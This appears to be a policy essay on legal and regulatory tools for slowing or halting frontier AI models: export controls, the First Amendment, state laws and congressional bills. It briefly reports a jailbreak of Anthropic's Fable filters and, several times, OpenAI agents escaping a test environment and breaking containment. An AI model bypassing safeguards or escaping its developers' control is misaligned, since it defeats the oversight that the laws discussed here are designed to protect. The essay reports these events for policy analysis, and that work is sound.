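The figures support part of the administration's case. If American companies alone halted for a year or more, they could well lose the lead. But they would not lose it over a few weeks of mandatory testing. Chinese developers are already close behind, even though American developers have faced very little federal regulation.

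Like the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court has rejected the claim that one country's restraint is pointless. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the agency argued that rising emissions from China and India would cancel out any reduction from American cars. The Court answered that a reduction would slow the growth of global emissions whatever happened elsewhere, and that governments normally deal with huge problems one step at a time. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Urgenda*. So the law can justify acting against someone who contributes only part of a danger. American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide at the time of *Massachusetts*, and the American share of frontier AI is far larger.

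The climate comparison is limited because slowing American developers might put a foreign government ahead of the United States, whereas requiring cleaner cars does not. These rulings are a good answer to the objection that restraint by one country achieves nothing, but not to the objection that it would make the world more dangerous.

### Proposals to slow down together

If every leading developer slowed down at once, none would lose its place. Amodei's essay proposes starting with outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement with China. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the agreement would ban uses such as designing biological weapons and require tests before release. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to automate AI development and let the two countries pause development altogether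 if the risks were too high.

Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, both meant to hold China back. LawAI sees a tension between restricting a country's AI industry and asking that country for a deal. China's reaction supports this view, since Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Cooperation still seems possible, though. Xi Jinping has said that AI should always remain under human control, and in September he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, The Standard reports.

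OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November 2026, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

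Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The companies agree that they need a common limit, but if Kaplan is right, they do not yet have a reliable way to tell who has crossed it.

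Critics of the companies' proposals suspect their motives. Vice President Vance called the requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The columnist in The Blaze thinks large companies can absorb the costs of compliance and shape common standards more easily than new competitors. Any licensing system does carry this risk, although a rule that applied only to the most expensive models would spare most small companies. The companies' conduct also gives some reason for doubt, since none of them had named a model it would delay because of the slowdown when TechRadar looked in September.

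An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break American antitrust law, which is one reason the companies might need the government's help. An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the record of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a warning. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified the treaty, and four more have acquired them since. The essay credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. That may be so, but four new nuclear states in more than half a century is slow growth, and an AI agreement that worked as well would be a considerable success.

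### A state that can switch off models

People who distrust the government worry about what else it would do with the power to halt a model, a power that people who distrust the companies often want it to have. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* and opposes pauses and bans on AI development. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* criticizes even a single federal framework to replace conflicting state laws, and asks which government powers would compromise liberty instead of protecting it.

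A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows that the worry is reasonable. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball explains that Anthropic's 2024 contract restricted the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that choose and kill targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 a senior official decided the contract's restrictions were too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. Anthropic largely held to the two on surveillance and weapons, and the department ended the contract and designated the company a supply chain risk, which limits defence contractors' use of Claude. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Ball, noted that the government usually reserves this label for companies such as Huawei that the Chinese state effectively controls.

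Federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. An official who could halt any model could put even more pressure on a company that refused to help with surveillance.

But officials did this without any statute on frontier AI, so declining to pass one would not remove the danger. A law could list the grounds for halting a model, require evidence and give the company a quick hearing before a judge. Such a law might well leave less room for abuse than the broad national security powers the government already has. The fear of abuse therefore supports passing a narrow law more than it supports passing none.

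### Code, weights and free speech

The US Constitution already guards against some abuses of this kind, and the same protections limit what a well-meaning government could do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat policies that require developers to get approval before releasing a model or that classify dangerous AI research as secret. Mark and Scher support restraint, so their account of the obstacles is unlikely to be an excuse for inaction.

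The First Amendment protects speech, and computer code can count as speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish and teach an algorithm he had written. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech. The Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, which is meant for machines rather than people to read. Neither ruling binds other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether code is speech.

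Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the model's weights. Their reason is that engineers discuss algorithms with each other, but nobody uses the trillions of numbers in a model's weights to communicate ideas. They acknowledge the objection that a language model exists to produce language, so it may be impossible to separate its machinery from the speech it produces. They also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model as the user's speech.

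If the First Amendment applies, the form of the restriction matters a great deal. Courts presume that a ban on publication, which lawyers call a "prior restraint", is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Secrecy rules for AI research would have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, and Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for treating a speculative risk, even one to human existence, as sufficient.

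A licensing system has better prospects. According to Mark and Scher, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts are also more lenient when a rule does not depend on what the speech is about. A rule against models that evade their operators' control might qualify, but a rule against giving instructions for biological weapons probably would not. The government would then have to show that the weapons rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

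That test is demanding, but the government has passed it before. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think a rule about biological weapons would resemble that case, but that the danger of losing control of AI may be too abstract for some judges.

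### Hearings and the powers of agencies

The government also cannot take away a valuable licence without a fair procedure. Georgia once suspended the licences of uninsured drivers who had been in accidents unless they put up money to cover possible damages. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the state must first give the driver a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility of fault. An AI company with a licensed model could demand a hearing on the same basis.

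Emergencies are an exception to the requirement of a prior hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food without one, and Mark and Scher expect judges to let officials suspend a model's licence before hearing from the company if the danger is imminent. They recommend that licences expire unless renewed, so that no company acquires a permanent right to one. A company that had spent heavily on a model might still claim compensation if the government stopped its release.

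The limits on agencies may be a greater obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorised the EPA to make a decision of such economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old, general law would probably lose in court. Mark and Scher concluded in September 2025 that no agency had clear authority to license them and that Congress would have to grant it.

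Even with that authority, an agency would be slow to issue a rule. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. By then, on Raschka's estimate, open-weight developers would have caught up with the model that prompted the rule.

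Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", as aviation officials did after the September 2001 attacks to revoke the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk. But judges read this exception narrowly, and one rejected it when health officials used it to require masks on public transport. People who fear official abuse have reason to resist a wider exemption, because public comment is one way outsiders can catch a bad rule before it takes effect.

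### xAI's challenge to California

A lawsuit over a much milder law is already testing some of these arguments. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to block it.

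Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains xAI's two main claims. The first is that its training data is a trade secret, so forcing it to publish details takes its property without compensation. The second is that the law compels it to speak. *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, lets the government fairly easily require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts. xAI wants courts to confine that rule to preventing deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale.

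On 5 March 2026 the district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. It found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty, which did not help xAI's case.

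xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending in late July 2026. In a brief filed that month with a coalition of scholars and civil society groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared the summaries to ingredient labels on food. They relied on a 2025 decision in which the same court applied the more lenient rules for commercial speech to reports that drug companies must make. In 2024, however, the court had sided with X, Musk's social media company, against a California law requiring platforms to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The source of a dataset seems much closer to a plain fact than a company's view of what counts as extremism, so California has the better argument.

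If xAI won its free speech argument against disclosing training data, Sokhansanj thinks the same argument would call into question the safety disclosures that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require from frontier developers. The trade secret claim threatens SB 53 less, because that law lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

A victory for California would settle less, because the March ruling was based on how little evidence xAI had produced. A company that could identify a specific secret it would have to reveal might do better, especially against a law that demanded more detail. The published summaries are quite general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts them as sufficient, xAI's trade secret claim becomes much weaker, but the public learns little about what went into the models.

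## Using powers the executive already has

Mark and Scher concluded in September 2025 that no agency had clear authority to license frontier models. Nine months later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence under export control law for two of its models. Congress wrote that law for goods and technology leaving the country. Within hours, none of Anthropic's customers could use either model.

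### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Fable was available to the public, with filters meant to block dangerous requests.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use two of Anthropic's models, and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order did not cover Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

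Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack as Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but by its account, the government had offered only verbal evidence when it acted.

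On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 companies and federal agencies (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*) use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The company promised to give officials earlier access to new models, tell them about serious bypasses and provide computing power for government tests. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but blocks harmless coding requests more often too.

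### Treating an answer as an export

A licence requirement makes a transaction illegal unless an agency approves it first. The Commerce Department usually publishes lists of items that need an export licence. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement on that company at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one against all foreigners.

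The "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. It does not apply to permanent residents. The rule fits an engineer who works directly with a model's weights, since the weights are the technology. It fits a customer less well, because a customer types questions and reads answers without seeing the weights or the code.

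Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. The Commerce Department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover such access.

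The department's best argument is probably that distillation lets foreign rivals copy some of a model's abilities through access alone. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would support a rule against dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. The government could defend such a ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work.

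One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The statute, as published on FindLaw, covers only technologies identified through an interagency process that includes public notice and comment, so a challenger could question whether that process had covered Claude.

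The other provision concerns the risk that military intelligence services will obtain American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers six named countries, including China and Russia, and two further groups of countries. The provision could justify cutting off users with links to those services, but it is much harder to see how it could justify requiring a licence for office workers in Canada.

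### What review the company could get

The order's great advantage was that it took effect the same evening, while an ordinary rule can take months. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the argument that officials who fear a dangerous export should stop it first and settle the technical merits later.

That argument assumes someone will settle the merits later, and the law makes this unlikely. Lutnick's letter named a category of risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said officials had not put the letter through interagency review,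 because the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reports.

Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections under which companies normally ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary decision. The U.S. Code (2021) guarantees a hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty, but not before it sends a letter like Lutnick's. Anthropic was therefore guaranteed a hearing only if it disobeyed the letter first, which few executives would risk because a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

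A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a federal lawsuit in June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company said the shutdown had done "existential" harm to its business. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department could use the same legal theory again.

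### Dangers that start at home

Export control is poorly suited to many of the dangers people fear from frontier AI. The terms of Lutnick's letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable. The order protected Americans from other Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving its domestic customers.

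The order also did not forbid training. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, the company had not exported anything. Officials have some indirect leverage over development, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers and the letter covered those at Anthropic. But Rozenshtein points out that keeping those researchers away from a model could remove the people who would make it safer.

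The regulations make an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, so they might not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. If so, the government would have less power over a developer whose model can't be recalled than over one that keeps control of its model and can still repair it.

### Choosing the customers

On the day Lutnick relaxed the Mythos order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 government-approved organisations. It had received a request to do so, but no export control letter. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and officials gave feedback. SmarterX quotes Sam Altman as saying that a required preview period for finding weaknesses was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

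Critics say this amounts to a licensing system with no published criteria or appeal, in which officials can favour some companies over others. The treatment of Anthropic partly supports that complaint. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with the company, publicly celebrated the order. Officials may have had good security reasons for treating Anthropic differently, but outsiders could not check them.

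The administration denies that it runs a licensing system. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced the wider release of GPT-5.6 in July, a White House official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited an executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to share new models voluntarily up to 30 days before release and rules out mandatory licensing. Yet Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days after the president signed the order. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. Companies will probably not feel free to refuse to share their models when the official saying this has already switched off a competitor's.

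Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* offers a better defence of the government's role. It argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that affect national security, though it calls the White House's improvised approach "extremely sub-optimal". Anthropic was already choosing who could use Mythos before the government stepped in. Letting the people who defend power grids and banks use a model first also gives them time to repair their systems, which is a good argument for releasing such models in stages. It does not explain why the criteria for joining the first stage should be secret. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Altman called the review "a very productive process" once it was over.

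### Wartime production, emergencies and the Pentagon

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to put contracts needed for it ahead of other work. It also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, and President Trump cancelled the requirement on his first day back in office.

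Requiring developers to report is the most natural use of the Act for AI safety. A president might try to go further by allocating computing capacity away from training and towards defence work. But the Act is meant to boost production, and a president who used it to leave data centres idle would face the objection, based on *West Virginia v. EPA*, that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of such importance. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

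The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The Treasury has used the Act to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it could probably stop an AI company from serving named foreign customers. The Act would do little about an American developer whose model was the threat.

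The emergency powers act also protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says the export regulations lack this limit. But the Commerce Secretary may not use section 4817, which Lutnick cited, against technology described in the subsection that contains this protection. Anthropic could therefore have raised much the same objection to the June order.

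The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in February 2026 applied only to military business. Anyone else could still buy Claude, and the designation did not restrict what Anthropic could train. The dispute was over Anthropic's own limits on military use, not reckless development. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious. By April the dispute was before two federal courts, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction from Judge Lin but was still fighting the designation in mid-June.

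### The task force of October 2026

The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force of that name, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The president can use such a body to tell departments to share information and agree on a policy, but he cannot give it powers over private companies that Congress has not granted. To stop a release, the task force would have to persuade an official who already had the legal power, such as the Commerce Secretary, to act.

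Under section 4817, the Commerce Secretary must consider what the director of national intelligence reports about threats when deciding on a licence. A task force under the same director could supply those reports early and bring in the departments that Kessler said he did not need to consult in June. That might make the next order better informed, but it would not give the company a better chance of a hearing.

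### Why nobody can make the president act

Someone who thought Fable was still dangerous on 30 June could not have forced Lutnick to keep the controls. The exemption that limits a company's access to court also covers the provision that lets judges compel action "unlawfully withheld". Section 4817 says the Secretary "shall" establish controls, but only "appropriate" ones, and only on technologies the interagency process has already identified. Even without the exemption, a judge would be unlikely to find an enforceable duty in those words, given *Castle Rock* and *Norton*.

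The Defense Production Act and the emergency powers act more clearly leave the president to decide whether to use the powers they grant. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a claimant cannot use that Act to challenge the president's own inaction. The Pentagon's supply chain powers are also discretionary. Members of Congress introduced a bill in July to create a statutory "kill switch", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), but a new power to halt a model would not by itself require anyone to use it.

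Even senior members of Congress have trouble getting the executive to use the powers it has. In October 2025 the chairmen of four committees wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security, asking it to act in specific high-risk sectors, such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. At the July hearing a Republican congressman was still asking Kessler why the bureau had not acted. The hearing was about the bureau's request to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which was probably the committee's best leverage.

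## Statutes written for frontier AI developers

Legislators have begun to write laws specifically for frontier AI developers, so that officials need not adapt export controls to cover them. American states acted first, and their laws mostly require companies to explain how they handle catastrophic risk. Several bills in Congress would allow, but not require, the federal government to stop a dangerous model.

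The table compares three laws with three proposals. The proposals are the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft AEGIS Act that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices, and a bill on AI evaluation by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Lawmakers use the number of operations as a rough measure of how powerful the model is.

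| Law or bill | Who is covered | What harm counts | Main duties | Penalties | Who may halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | Nobody |
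| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Nobody |
| EU AI Act (in force) | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" |
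| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | As in California, plus help with cyber weapons | Framework, yearly audit, outside verification for the largest; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying a halt | Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Frontier developers | The same numbers, but only from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | Framework, reports on new models, independent evaluation, incident reports | Linked to revenue in Anthropic's June framework | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
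| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations | Loss of control, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, erosion of civil liberties and others | Take part in government testing | At least $1 million per day | Nobody, but release is illegal without taking part |

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 omits that ban and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to the legislature's digest, which CalMatters reproduces, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency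 Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

Later American bills have largely copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

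Each company writes its own framework, so a company that sets lenient rules and follows them may break no law. The state also has few ways to find out whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

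SB 53's incident reporting rules also have a gap, because they count a loss of control as reportable only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, so the law would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on amendments that dropped the ban. The amended act is somewhat stricter than SB 53 on reporting, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

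Illinois has since enacted SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts it, the California and New York laws, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus may reflect what governors and companies will accept as much as what would reduce the danger, since California and New York both considered banning unsafe releases but enacted laws without such a ban.

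### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The 10²⁵ threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other evidence, such as how many people use it. This flexibility is useful because better training methods let companies do more with less computing power. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise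 its computing threshold but not lower it.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can then request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission must have a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk before it requests new safeguards on that ground. The Act requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate" and sets no minimum number of deaths.

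Geography limits this power more than the legal test does. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop a company from training one in California or selling it to Americans. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. If an official panel of independent scientists formally alerts the Commission to a dangerous model, the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to.

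### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require everyone who had trained a model above the threshold to publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, and to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident need not involve harm. One is losing control of a model, so an escape like the one in July would count.

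Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework, and would pay an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it. They would have to register with the department before developing or operating a frontier model. Registration is much weaker than a licence, because a company would only have to file a form and pay a fee.

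Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the department. Unlike the auditor, it would judge whether the framework was good enough, and it would report at least every six months. It would need access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work would cover models the company used only internally.

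The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This standard is hard to apply, though sensible in principle, because nobody has reliable odds for an AI catastrophe and a company that expects its model to cure diseases can put almost any figure on the benefits. The bill sets no penalty for declining to follow the verifier's recommendations, although the department's regulations might require corrective action in some cases.

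The Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before halting a model. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than it first looks because the disaster itself could be some way off. A model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen might qualify on the day of its release, even if nobody was yet planning an attack.

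The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the company received it. It could cover training and internal use as well as release. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too imminent to allow that. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Courts could intervene before a final order only on constitutional grounds.

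A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew the final order only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could face ten years in prison. An order would also cover later models trained substantially on the halted model's outputs, which would stop a company from rebuilding that model under another name.

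Anthropic had far fewer of these protections in June. The bill would also stop other officials, including the president, from using any other route to halt a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This may not change much, because the June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the technology, and an official who cited that risk again could claim to be acting on a ground other than imminent catastrophic risk.

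### Anthropic's draft, step by step

Politico reported on AEGIS on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the process for halting a model would begin with an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department. The AI company could pay the evaluator, provided the fee did not depend on the result. If the evaluator found an "imminent enumerated risk" in one of the company's models, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, which could be some time after it first became worried.

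The Commerce Secretary would then decide whether the risk was real and whether to go to court. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, because it could not do so itself.

Critics have focused on the threshold for stopping a model. The government could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this would not cover a model likely to kill only a few people, or harms outside the three listed causes, such as AI-powered fraud. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the July escape of OpenAI's agents fell far short of the threshold.

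Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came from California law. He said it would not excuse companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools, but conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also said the draft would require companies to report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems. By his account, OpenAI would have had to report the July escape, though the damage already done would not have given the government grounds to halt the models.

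The requirement that the risk be imminent is probably a bigger obstacle than the numbers. If judges took "imminent" to mean that an attack was about to happen, the requirement could exclude even the worst dangers. The numbers apply to what a model might do, and a model that helps someone start an epidemic could easily kill more than 50 people. Cyberattacks are less likely to meet the threshold, because they may do great damage without killing anyone or costing a provable billion dollars. Congress could address much of the criticism by using the FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent", without changing either number.

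The other dispute is about whether a court should review the government's decision to halt a model before it takes effect. Cimino argues that it should, and under a meaningful standard, because the power to halt a model is substantial. He compares this to how courts handle urgent dangers from chemicals or in workplaces. Mowshowitz answers that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also worries that the government would see little of what happens inside a company except through an evaluator the company had chosen. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

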